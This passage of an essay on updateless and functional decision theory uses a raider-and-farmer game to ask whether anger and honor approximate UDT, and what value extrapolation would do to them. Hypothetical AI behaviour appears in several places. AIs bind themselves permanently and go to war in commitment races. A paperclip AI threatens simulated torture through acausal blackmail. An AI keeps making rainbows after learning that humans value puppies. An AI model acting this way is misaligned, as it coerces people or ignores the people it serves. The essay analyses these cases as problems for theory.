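Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E).

A policy assigns an output to every possible input, so the agent can do this calculation before it receives any input. When the agent receives X, it looks up *f*(X).

### Why choose the whole policy at once?

*Updateless Decision Theory* shows how the first version can go wrong. An experimenter flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

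Suppose the coin lands heads, and a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is a chance *r* that it would have chosen $20 on tails. Choosing $20 is worth 20*r* and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − *r*), so it chooses $10 if *r* is below 1/3. It may reason the same way on tails, in which case its low estimate is correct and it always gets $10. A UDT 1.1 agent compares complete policies, finds that "choose $20 either way" is the best, and gets $20.

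The owner could get stuck in the same way. Suppose raiders can come by day or by night and know what he would do in each case. If he expects to leave daytime raids unpunished, retaliating at night gains him nothing, because raiders will come by day. The same reasoning applies in reverse, so under UDT 1.0 he might leave both kinds of raid unpunished. Under UDT 1.1 he considers retaliating in both cases and sees that this would keep raiders away.

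Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, is a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would follow if that function gave a different output wherever anyone computes it, including in a predictor's model of the agent. FDT answers this question by altering a diagram of causes. According to Soares, Dai doesn't accept this method and would prefer to use ordinary conditional probabilities.

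FDT can have the same trouble as UDT 1.0. In 2025, a writer on LessWrong described a guard and an inmate who use the same decision procedure in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Their different roles give them different inputs, so FDT treats their choices as independent, and both defect. Agents with the policy "cooperate in either role" would do better, so an FDT agent who foresaw this game would want to follow a different theory.

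### The raider game with undeterrable raiders

Suppose raiders know the owner's policy, but a share *u* of them cannot be deterred. If he always retaliates, only those raiders come, and each leaves him at −6, so his average is −6*u* per potential raider. If he never retaliates, all the raiders come and his average is −4.

| Share of undeterrable raiders (*u*) | Always retaliate | Never retaliate | Better policy |
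|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | Retaliate |
| 0.1 | −0.6 | −4 | Retaliate |
| 0.5 | −3 | −4 | Retaliate |
| 0.9 | −5.4 | −4 | Let raids go |

Retaliating against raids and not retaliating are equally good policies when *u* is 2/3. A UDT owner retaliates when *u* is lower and doesn't when it is higher. A CDT owner never retaliates, and an angry owner retaliates at any *u*.

In this version of the game, only undeterrable raiders attack, so the UDT owner knows that retaliating won't deter the man who raided him. If the two will never meet again, retaliating brings no later gain either. When *u* is below 2/3 he still retaliates, and an onlooker couldn't tell this from revenge, but he does it because it is part of the policy that kept the others away.

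He can also do better than an angry owner by choosing from more than two policies. Raiders stay away if the chance of retaliation is above 40%. If he retaliates at random after slightly more than 40% of raids, an undeterrable raider leaves him at about −4.8 on average instead of −6, so this policy is better than never retaliating as long as *u* is below 5/6. But it leaves no margin for error, because raiders all come if they put the chance at 35%.

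### Where anger and UDT give different answers

A temper reflects something like a prior. Natural selection and upbringing favored tempers that did well against the opponents people used to meet, and a man keeps the same temper when he moves to a city full of police officers and drunk strangers. A UDT owner can plan for the move. If he thinks he is equally likely to end up in a district where *u* is 0.1 or one where it is 0.9, always retaliating is worth −3 on average and never retaliating is worth −4. Retaliating only where *u* is 0.1 is worth −2.3, so he adopts that policy and checks which district he is in when he arrives.

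Anger and UDT also serve different goals. A temper that gave a man more surviving children but shortened his life by ten years could spread, even if he would much rather have had the ten years. A man who follows UDT pursues whatever he himself wants. If he wants revenge for its own sake, he may retaliate even when it deters nobody.

An owner who follows UDT would set a larger penalty when the raider had more to gain, whereas the participants in Sell's experiments expected less anger when the offender gained more. An apology often ends anger, but a UDT owner who expected no further dealings with the raider would accept one only if the raider also returned the goods. Otherwise, raiders would learn to apologize and keep what they took.

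Both kinds of owner can make exceptions for people who don't know what they are doing. A UDT owner might spare drunk raiders, but only if few sober ones could pass as drunk. Suppose one raider in ten is drunk and undeterrable, and the rest are sober. Sparing the drunk ones saves the owner 0.2 per potential raider. But if a share *d* of the sober raiders can fake drunkenness, they will now raid him too, and he loses 3.6*d*. The exception is worth making only if fewer than about one sober raider in eighteen can fake it.

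Honor and UDT differ over promises that the other person can't check. Suppose a lift is worth *B* to a traveler and he has promised to pay *c* for it. The driver can tell with probability *q* whether he will pay, and otherwise takes him anyway. A traveler who pays gets *B* − *c*, and one who doesn't gets (1 − *q*)*B* on average. Paying is the better policy, and the one UDT prescribes, if *q* is above *c*/*B*. If the lift saves his life, which he values at $1 million, and the price is $1,000, he should pay even if the driver can tell with only two travelers in a thousand. If the lift is worth only $1,200 to him, he should pay only if the driver can tell with more than five in six. A man of honor would pay in both cases, whatever *q* is. People who can't tell whether a promise will be kept are therefore safer dealing with a man of honor than with someone who follows UDT.

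### When the other side threatens first

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a LessWrong post, describes a blackmailer who knows something embarrassing about you and demands $100 to keep quiet. He is very good at predicting people, and a failed threat would leave him slightly worse off, so he makes the threat only if he expects you to pay. Once threatened, a CDT agent would pay if exposure were worse than losing $100. A UDT agent would have a policy of refusing, so the blackmailer would not threaten it.

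Real blackmailers are less careful. Suppose exposure would be as bad for you as losing $1,000, and a share *v* of blackmailers will threaten you whatever they expect you to do, and expose you if you refuse. The rest threaten only people they expect to pay. Refusing then loses you $1,000*v* on average, while paying loses you $100, because every blackmailer threatens people who pay. Refusing is the better policy if *v* is below one in ten. A proud man refuses without calculating this, which serves him well against blackmailers who choose their victims but badly against those who threaten anyone.

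A raider might instead make himself undeterrable by swearing in public that he will raid the farm whatever happens. If the owner gives way to such oaths, every raider will swear one. A reader of Martín Soto's work on updatelessness, discussed below, suggests resisting such opponents enough that they wish they had coordinated instead. An angry man would resist without this reasoning, because the oath itself would enrage him. Soto asks why an opponent should accept another player's idea of fair resistance when he could just as well commit to punishing it.

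### Both need someone who can predict them

Updateless decision theory recommends a policy of retaliation when *q*(1 − *u*) is above 1/3, where *q* is the chance that raiders read the policy's owner correctly. A temper benefits its owner under the same condition, so the policy has to be as visible as a temper to be worth having.

The experiments with photographs in Tilburg and Amsterdam put *q* at roughly 0.1 for strangers. If raiders could read a UDT owner no better than that, he would not retaliate, even if every raider could be deterred. So among strangers, a UDT owner would usually behave just like a CDT owner.

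A man who follows updateless decision theory may also be harder to read than an angry man. Raiders can see anger in a flushed face, but no facial expression shows updateless reasoning. To deter raiders, he would need a reputation, a published rule, or opponents who could inspect how he makes decisions. If extrapolation replaced a man's temper with updateless decision theory and nobody announced the change, raiders who had learned to fear angry men would see a calm one and attack.

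### Is anger an evolved approximation of UDT?

Anger resembles updateless decision theory (UDT) in a fairly exact sense. Selection favors a temper if people who have it do better on average over all their encounters, including the raids that never happened. A UDT owner also averages over all those encounters, but weights them by his prior instead of by how often they occurred in the past. The shared condition on *q* and *u* reflects this similarity.

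Anger also resembles a design that researchers have considered for combining commitment with learning, in which a small program that learns slowly sets policies for a larger program that learns fast. Selection and upbringing adjust a man's temper slowly, and what he learns on the night of the raid usually comes too late to change it.

But selection favors traits that do better than their rivals, which are not necessarily the best policies. In the overconfidence model of Heifetz and colleagues, the population settles on a bias that leaves everyone worse off. UDT agents who knew that they all reasoned alike would choose to be unbiased. Vengefulness also has to evolve from small amounts, which are harmful on their own, whereas a UDT owner can choose an effective penalty from the start.

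The approximation is also narrow. In counterfactual mugging, a problem that helped motivate UDT, a reliable predictor flips a coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on heads. Dai writes this as a short program in which an AI starts with $100. An AI that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. One that refuses ends with $100 either way.

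A UDT agent therefore pays on heads, even though it already knows it will get nothing back. No emotion would move a person to do the same. Nobody has wronged him, so he isn't angry, and he has promised nothing, so his honor isn't at stake. Anger and honor cover a few situations that were common in human history. In those situations, anger resembles a UDT policy because an angry person doesn't give up on retaliating just because the raid has already happened, though an apology can end his anger.

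### Which prior?

Because UDT relies so heavily on the agent's prior, a bad prior can do lasting damage. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, gives the example of an agent that thinks about conflict for three seconds, decides that its opponents will probably give way, and commits to being aggressive. Another minute's thought might have corrected that belief, but the agent has already committed not to let further thought change its behavior.

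Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize this as updatelessness. An updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it responds to news in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said this moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. The agent must still use its prior to decide which news should affect which decisions, and no rule for this works for every prior. For example, an owner will make the exception for drunk raiders if he thinks one sober raider in fifty can fake drunkenness, but not if he thinks one in ten can. He can't wait to see how raiders respond before deciding, because their response depends on what he would do after seeing it.

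Researchers also disagree about whether there is a correct prior. One, replying to Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), argued that priors are subjective and that agents do well in worlds that match their priors. By that standard, a quick temper suits the places where it evolved and needs no other justification. Dai said he would find it pretty unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary.

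In extrapolation, whether UDT protects the owner depends on the choice of prior. Under CEV, the AI would work out what the owner would want if he "knew more". If the AI treats the extra knowledge as an input to a policy chosen under his original prior, he can learn that the raider could not have been deterred and still retaliate. If it gives him a new prior that already contains this knowledge, the best policy under that prior is not to retaliate, and raiders who foresee this will attack.

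A designer could also choose a policy from too early a point. The first unsolved problem on Dai's list is that UDT assumes an agent has no indexical values, which are values that refer to the agent itself, such as wanting *me* to be safe. Humans seem to have them. If a selfish man chose his policy before he knew whether he would be the owner or the raider, he would have to weigh both roles, much as a utilitarian would. He would choose never to retaliate, because retaliation lowers the combined payoff. If he already knew he was the owner, he would commit to retaliating as long as *u* was below 2/3.

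### Probabilities for mathematical facts

McAllister's formulas are exact except for M, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". M has to supply the probability of each history given what the agent's program returns. But a program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. A program that retaliates has to evaluate what raiders would do if it didn't, even though its not retaliating is mathematically impossible.

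This is part of the wider problem of logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one hasn't yet worked out. Dai left it open in 2009, and *Updateless Decision Theory* still describes it as not properly formalized. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a recent defense of FDT, reports a critic's view that the question "what if this function had a different output?" can never have a well-defined answer, and leaves that issue to others.

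The owner can mostly avoid the problem. Raiders learn about him from gossip and from his face, so he can simply ask how they treat men known to retaliate. He would need harder reasoning if a raider predicted him by working through the same argument he was using. Dai doubts that humans can reason this way well, because UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which people can't do.

The question of what an agent should learn also applies to mathematical facts. Soto imagines a counterfactual mugger who uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that might meet him does better with a policy of paying even after it has calculated the digit. But an agent that ignored everything it worked out would be hopeless at most tasks. One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which agents change their policy in response to their own calculations but not their observations.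 Soto doubts that the line between the two is sharp. He also expects some agents to ignore certain calculations if doing so gives them an advantage over opponents who don't.

### Couldn't a CDT agent just commit itself?

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that agents don't need UDT to get its benefits. A CDT agent can commit itself in advance whenever it expects the commitment to have good effects. For example, a CDT owner who hears that raiders are coming would sign a contract that forces him to retaliate.

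Whether a CDT agent commits depends on when others predict its behavior. *Updateless Decision Theory* shows this with counterfactual mugging. If the predictor hasn't yet scanned the agent, a CDT agent will commit to paying, because the commitment will affect the scan. After the scan, it sees no point in committing, even if the coin is still in the air. Likewise, if a raider scouted the farm last month and won't look again, a CDT owner would gain nothing from committing today. A UDT owner retaliates if that is the policy he would have wanted the raider to find.

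*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* replies that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted them closely enough in the past to tell the two kinds of agent apart. That seems right. The bigger problem is that a CDT agent needs some means of committing itself. Someone with access to contracts, courts and witnesses may have one, but the owner in the raider game has only his temper. If extrapolation removes it and leaves him following CDT, he will want to commit himself and have no way to do so.

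### Deals with people who follow something else

UDT was attractive partly because it seemed to imply that clever agents would cooperate. Soto thinks their cooperation depends far too much on their starting beliefs. Two updateless agents with different priors can settle on incompatible policies, such as different ideas of a fair split. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve this, because each side also gets better at exploiting the other. He thinks bargaining is less like playing Go against a human than like playing against a copy of oneself, where winning doesn't get easier as one improves.

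Dai raises a related puzzle. Suppose nearly everyone in a population uses UDT, a few people use CDT, and nobody can tell who is who. They are paired to play a single prisoner's dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate because they expect most partners to reason as they do, and the CDT agents defect and do better. Frank's honest people have the same weakness, since they prosper only while they can recognize cheats. Dai concludes that a CDT agent may have a good reason not to become more like a UDT agent, and asks on what basis we can then call UDT an advance. One reply was that you always benefit when others wrongly think you resemble them, which explains how the CDT agents gain but doesn't help the UDT agents.

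Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then and knew of no definitive solution to any problem on his list.

### Learning without giving up commitments

In 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author introduced open-minded updatelessness, which tries to loosen UDT so that it can learn. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) defines it as allowing some changes in an agent's probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. For instance, an owner might realize that he had never considered raiders who steal because they are starving. He could then adopt the policy he would have chosen if he had thought of them at the start, while still refusing to let a raid go just because it has already happened. Soto thinks this is a sensible way to choose commitments, but that deciding what to update on remains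 as hard as before.

Learning is especially important for an executor that has to find out what people value. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Abram Demski shows how UDT can prevent this learning. In his example, an AI thinks it equally likely that humans value rainbows or puppies, and will be able to tell which within three seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The best policy is to look and then make whichever they value, which is worth 95 on average.

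Now suppose humans also care about what the AI would have done in the world where they valued the other thing. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If humans care about both worlds equally, making rainbows in both is worth 200 when they value rainbows and 0 when they don't, for an average of 100. Looking first is still worth only 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies.

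Vengeance and honor seem likely to be nosy in this way, since a man of honor has views on how everyone should respond to an insult, including people who don't share his code. An updateless executor that was unsure whether people valued revenge or mercy might therefore commit to one in advance and stick to it regardless of later evidence.

Demski's solution is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain among the possible values. Each gets at least as much as it would from an AI that learned in the ordinary way. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that minimum, which is called the Nash bargaining solution. If the possible values are rainbows and puppies, both might gain from a trade, and neither can get everything.

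Some readers doubted that the original result was a mistake. One argued that if both sets of values really care equally about both worlds, the AI should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that his method serves our true values better, whichever they are.

Demski also points out a weakness in the method. If one possible set of values is the exact opposite of another, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can never rise above zero. The method then gives the AI no reason to choose any improvement over ordinary learning, even one that would benefit everyone else. This matters a great deal for vengeance because "the raider's suffering is good" and "the raider's suffering is bad" are nearly exact opposites.

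### Honor toward one's past self

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* proposes treating its subject as "commitment theory", the study of how we should bind our future selves, rather than as decision theory. CDT or one of its rivals can then remain the theory of rational choice. Under commitment theory, people need only make a "great commitment" now to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. The post describes this commitment as good almost by definition and says it leads to the same acts as FDT. Its author doesn't prefer this framing but thinks skeptics may find it easier to accept.

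The post tests the idea on a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must open one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box, which will burn you to death if you open it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because he expected you to choose the right-hand box. If he had expected you to choose the left-hand box, he would have kept it empty. He makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

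Before the prediction, a policy of choosing the left-hand box looks excellent, because it almost certainly saves you the cleaning at a negligible risk of death. FDT therefore recommends opening the box with the bomb in it. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection to FDT, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has called the recommendation insane. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* traces the theory to the idea that we should judge how rational a pattern of behavior is by how good it is for the agent. Much like Parfit, he thinks a choice can be irrational even if the people who make it usually end up rich.

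Commitment theorists can agree that the choice is irrational and still make it. The post imagines one who weeps and reaches for the glitter but can't take it, because he would be betraying his past self and could never live with that. He finds "an honor" in keeping faith with that past self.

The post therefore relies on a sense of honor to hold people to a policy that their reasoning after the event would reject. If extrapolation removed that sense as a defect, a person who had made the great commitment might have no reason left to keep it. The post argues that such commitments are psychologically possible because telling yourself to get up early can be enough to get you out of bed. But someone who gets up early usually benefits later that day, whereas neither the owner who retaliates after his only raid nor the person opening the box can expect a later benefit. The post accepts that only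 evidence can show how far real people would go.

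## Whether removing these dispositions weakens bargaining and cooperation

Value extrapolation changes the values an executor acts on. It need not change the people those values came from, and it leaves open how the executor makes decisions. In the raider game, the owner could stay hot-tempered while an AI with gentler values guards his farm. Raiders would then worry about the AI's response and ignore the owner's. Whether he becomes easier to rob depends on whether the extrapolated values still include a wish for revenge, and on whether the AI chooses each act separately or keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand.

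### Four combinations

Suppose the executor can retaliate on the same terms as the owner, so that the owner loses 2 and the raider loses 10. Suppose also that raiders know what the executor would do. An executor that chooses by policy picks either "always retaliate" or "never retaliate". The table gives the owner's average material payoff per potential raider. The figures are an original calculation from the raider game, not a published result.

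| Wish for revenge | How the executor chooses | No raiders undeterrable | Half undeterrable | Nine in ten undeterrable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Act by act | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Kept | By policy | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Discarded | Act by act | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Discarded | By policy | 0 | −3 | −4 |

An executor that keeps the owner's wish for raiders to suffer, and gives each unit a raider loses a weight above 0.2, retaliates after every raid however it makes decisions. If the executor discards the wish and chooses act by act, the owner loses his protection. He then loses 4 per potential raider if they all respond to incentives. An executor that discards the wish but chooses by policy still deters the same raiders.

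Keeping the wish for revenge is wasteful when most raiders can't be deterred. If nine in ten can't be, the vengeful executor leaves the owner 1.4 worse off than an executor that lets raids go unpunished. The vengeful executor would not consider this a waste, because it values the raiders' losses enough to make up for the owner's.

A designer who keeps the wish also has to limit its strength. If the executor values each unit the raider loses at more than 1, it would rather be raided and retaliate than not be raided. It would then have a reason to encourage raids by hiding its temper and leaving the gate open. A weight between 0.2 and 1 on the raider's losses deters raiders without giving the executor that reason.

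Honor gives the same four combinations. A driver would lose 1 by giving a traveler a lift. The lift is worth 10 to the traveler, who has promised the driver a fifth of that. If the traveler's executor values keeping its word, or keeps to the best policy, the traveler ends with 8 and the driver with 1. If it does neither, the driver leaves without the traveler and both get 0, so a change in someone else's values leaves the driver worse off. Misplaced honor is also less harmful than misplaced vengeance. If the driver would have stopped anyway, the traveler gives up 2 by paying, but the driver receives it. Retaliating against an undeterrable raider destroys 12.

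### Who is on the other side

An executor's first opponents would probably be ordinary people whose values nobody has extrapolated. They would judge it, as they judge anyone, by what it did last time. If word spread that its values were gentle, some would raid the farm to test it. Retaliating against three such raids would leave the owner 6 worse off than letting them go, but deterring two later raids would more than make up for that. Even an executor that chooses act by act would therefore retaliate if it expected many more potential raiders to hear that it had. It would fail to protect the owner mainly in one-time encounters that nobody else observes.

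Rival AI systems, unlike people, might be able to read one another's programs, which would make a policy much easier to see than a person's temper. But extrapolating the values behind one system does not make its rivals less aggressive, and they may demand much more than a farmer's goods.

Third, one system may be so powerful that it has no rivals. It could stop raids before they start, so it would have nobody to deter and would lose no bargaining power by discarding vengefulness. The only reason to keep the trait would be that people value it for its own sake.

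Some writers doubt that any system could be sure it has no rivals. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), imagines a peaceful humanity in 2050 whose AI simulates alternative histories. In half the simulations, an AI that wants only paperclips has taken over. It guesses that it is being simulated and warns the people responsible that a copy of it elsewhere in the universe will one day simulate and torture them unless they make paperclips. People who have not decided in advance how to respond to such a threat give in.

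The post's remedy is to commit, before running any such simulation, to ignoring threats and to answering any harm with half as much harm. This is a rule of revenge, though people would adopt it without anger. The scenario relies on acausal trade, meaning deals between agents who can predict each other but not interact, and it is an open question whether such deals will ever matter.

### Forgiveness that wrongdoers expect

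If people expect extrapolation to remove vengefulness, deterrence could weaken before any extrapolation takes place. Suppose a raid gains raiders 4 but carries a 50% chance that somebody will eventually make them lose 10. The raid is then worth −1 on average, so they stay away. If they come to believe there is a 30% chance that an AI acting for a more forgiving humanity will take over first and let them off, the chance of punishment falls to 35%. A raid is then worth 0.5 on average, which gives them a reason to attack.

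The extrapolated humanity would be in the same position as the owner just after a raid. It would have no reason to punish anyone unless it chose its actions by a general policy rather than case by case, and that policy would deter wrongdoers only if they knew about it before they acted.

Expecting to be forgiven probably has a tiny effect on ordinary crime, because hardly any criminals consider value extrapolation when planning a crime. It matters more for people who build or control powerful AI, since they are the most likely to have thought about extrapolation and could take far more than an ordinary criminal. One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV was to give people no reason to fight over it. Expected forgiveness helps in one way, because people who need not fear the winners have less reason to fight to the end. But it also means that someone who tries to seize the system and fails has less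 to lose.

Making wrongdoers return what they took would not be enough to deter them. A raider who has an 80% chance of having to return the 4 he took still gains 0.8 on average. An executor with new wealth to share out could do better by withholding part of a wrongdoer's portion and giving it to others. If the executor lost nothing by doing so, this would be a warning in Parfit's sense and not a threat, so even an executor without vengefulness could make it credible. But the extrapolated people would have to prefer, at least slightly, that someone else had the wrongdoer's portion, and they might not if they had come to love him as much as anyone.

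### Refusing without indignation

In the ultimatum game, responders who reject insulting offers make greed less profitable, and indignation is one reason they do. Yudkowsky has tried to show how an agent could do the same by calculation. His *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) starts with two players who can read each other's programs and face four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One player proposes a deal that gives itself 14 and the other 9. The other player would do better with 9 than with 8, but a player known to accept such deals will never be offered a better one, so Yudkowsky thinks the other player should refuse.

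But the proposer might sincerely think that 11 for the other player and 13 for itself is fair, and refuse 12 each with the same indignation. Yudkowsky suggests that they settle for something like 10 for the other player and 11 for the proposer. Both then get less than they consider fair, and the proposer also gets less than the 12 it would have had under an equal split. Neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness, and both get more than 8.

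Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other thinks it deserves. Here the players would get 11 and 12, which is better for both. Another reader objected that each player could then reduce the other's share at no loss to itself, so even a slightly spiteful player would do so. Under Yudkowsky's version, a player who claims too much always ends up worse off. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later generalized the idea by giving each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

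Yudkowsky has also described a randomized version for single offers. Suppose there are 12 units to divide and the responder considers 6:6 fair. If the proposer offers 7:5, keeping 7, the responder accepts with a probability just under 6/7. If he offers 9:3, the responder accepts with a probability just under 2/3. In both cases the proposer averages just under 6 units, so he gains nothing by asking for more than half.

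| Proposer asks for | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer averages | Responder averages | Units lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Certain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 6/7 | 6 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3/4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 2/3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The last column shows the losses from honest disagreement. A proposer who sincerely believes he has earned 7 loses almost nothing by asking for it, since he still averages about 6, as he would under an equal split, but the responder averages 1.7 less. If the proposer believes he has earned 9 and asks for it, an average of 4 of the 12 units are lost, compared with all 12 if the responder always refused a 9:3 offer.

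Human indignation produces rejection rates close to those this rule recommends. A responder who followed the rule would reject just over 37.5% of offers in which the proposer keeps 80%. As a group, responders in the Utrecht ultimatum game rejected 33.3% of such offers, though none of them was calculating these odds. At that rate, greedy offers were only slightly profitable.

Against stubborn proposers, the rule does better than refusing every unfair offer out of pride. Suppose proposers can ask for 6 or 9, and a share *h* of them will ask for 9 whatever the responder does. The others ask for 9 only if that is more profitable than asking for 6. A responder who accepts everything always gets 3. One who follows the rule averages 6 − 4*h*, and one who refuses every unfair offer averages 6 − 6*h*. Following the rule therefore beats accepting everything if *h* is below 3/4, but refusing every unfair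 offer does so only if *h* is below 1/2.

But calculated refusal is still a commitment. Once the proposer has offered a 9:3 split, the responder gets 3 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so an executor that chooses act by act accepts. The rule can replace indignation only if the executor chooses by policy and proposers know this. Yudkowsky adds that the responder must consider what else the proposer could do. Refusing doesn't deter a proposer who can make the same offer to someone else.

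Refusal also works only against someone who needs the other side's agreement. Parfit argued that if everyone could read each other perfectly, each person would probably do best to become trustworthy and to ignore threats. Ignoring threats would protect the owner from a man who uses them to demand his goods, but not from a raider who just takes them. Against raiders, the owner still needs something like retaliation, though he can limit it in the same way, by retaliating just often enough to make raids unprofitable.

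### Commitment races

The rule for refusing offers assumes that the responder already has an idea of what is fair. Agents who settle on different ideas of fairness before they meet may end up fighting. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

He calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. Among such agents, whoever commits first can control the others. In Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Being first depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time, so an agent gets ahead if the others learn of its commitment before making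 their own.

The calculating owner is a coward in this sense, because after a raid he considers only what he can still lose. Anger and honor make people care about how the situation came about, so a man who resents the raid will not simply adapt to the raider's success.

The race pushes agents to commit early, when they know least. They would all do better if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by moving before the others. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, so they go to war when they meet many years later.

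The two standards can conflict. Suppose the AIs have 12 units to divide, and the second has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have had, so the first gets 8 and the second 4. If the first AI insists on 8 and the second on 6, each sees the other as a bully, though neither wants more than it thinks fair. If the second AI followed Yudkowsky's rule, it would accept 4 about three-quarters of the time, and they would lose 3 units on average rather than fight over all 12.

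Feuds can start in much the same way, when one clan regards a killing as fair retaliation for an earlier death and the other regards it as a new crime. Each believes it is only enforcing the rules. One of Kokotajlo's readers knew of groups of people who had permanently stopped cooperating because they followed slightly different principles, even though they were trying hard to be rational.

Human feuds can end, though, because anger fades, people accept apologies, and sons may care less than their fathers did. Kokotajlo fears that AI systems would lack these ways out, because an AI could bind itself permanently just by changing its code. He contrasts this with Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, who needed his father's murder to give him a lifelong purpose. An AI might also find it easier to prove its commitments, be harder to retaliate against, and have less reason to care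 about its reputation. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

A commitment influences only people who know about it, so one defense is to avoid learning of it. Another reader pointed out that a driver in Chicken can wear a blindfold, which makes it pointless for the other driver to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself much like making a commitment, and that two drivers who misjudge each other can still crash.

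The 2025 post on superintelligence tried to base a solution on this kind of deliberate ignorance. Two AIs each decide how much of a pie to demand before looking at the other's demand. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each AI destroys part of the other's share, and destroys more the further it falls short of its own demand. When both demand 51%, they get 47% each. By the same arithmetic, they would get 20% each if both demanded 60%, and nothing if both demanded two thirds.

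Within days, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An opponent could make itself as unresponsive as a rock with an ultimatum painted on it. An AI could make an exception and give in, as long as the opponent had bound itself without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless because the exception can't have encouraged the opponent, but if enough AIs reason this way, turning into a rock becomes the winning move. A reader answered that refusing a rock's ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, much as retaliation punishes the decision to raid. The author thought this might be right, but now says only that the method could stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

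### Are human defenses better than a simple rule?

Yudkowsky told Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when someone seems committed. If a player demanded $6 out of $10 and threatened to leave them both with nothing otherwise, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability just under 5/6, even if the player had committed first. Kokotajlo accepted that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well. He was less confident about the AI systems people will build, because the standard accounts of rationality that experts would recommend, including causal decision theory (CDT), produce cowardly agents.

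Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and had made little progress. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. Dai thought it plausible that everyone would just try to win the races by being as clever as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve, and said he had only described properties that a solution should have.

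Kokotajlo then suggested that perhaps no simple decision theory, including UDT, does well among many different agents who can learn about one another and make binding commitments. The best 10% of humans, or even the best 90%, might outperform any such theory. People have inherited or learned defenses against exploitation, such as oaths that they lose status for breaking and ideas of fairness that have been useful between people from different cultures. Where many agents have such defenses, bullying mostly leads to fights, so agents have less reason to try it.

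Kokotajlo counts vengeance among these defenses. He wrote that someone who seeks revenge for a murdered family is arguably keeping a commitment made at birth. He had once resolved to be updateless, but was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to it. He suspected he was better off with the commitments that had served his ancestors for generations.

He also sketched an artificial equivalent, an agent that pursues its goals in the ordinary way but rejects any plan that its internal detector classifies as letting someone exploit it. This rule would serve the same function as indignation, without the feeling. The protection would be only as good as the detector, and an opponent who could simulate the agent might search for a trick that the detector misses.

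DiGiovanni objected that such a defense works reliably only if potential exploiters respond to incentives, and they might instead reason the same way and commit to never accepting a fair deal. Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, though others may still hurt it. The two largely agreed on this. DiGiovanni added that an opponent who carries out a threat at a loss may not be stupid, because the commitment could have looked worthwhile at the time. In terms of the raider game, commitment races can turn ordinary raiders into ones that can't be deterred.

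DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that a policy of demanding a fair share and refusing unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are avoids conflict if everyone adopts it, or if the other side adjusts to it. But someone who adopts the policy refuses to adjust to the other side, for fear of exploitation, and the other side may do the same. Making both agents updateless would not solve this, because each would avoid responding to the other's demand and they would still be in a game of Chicken.

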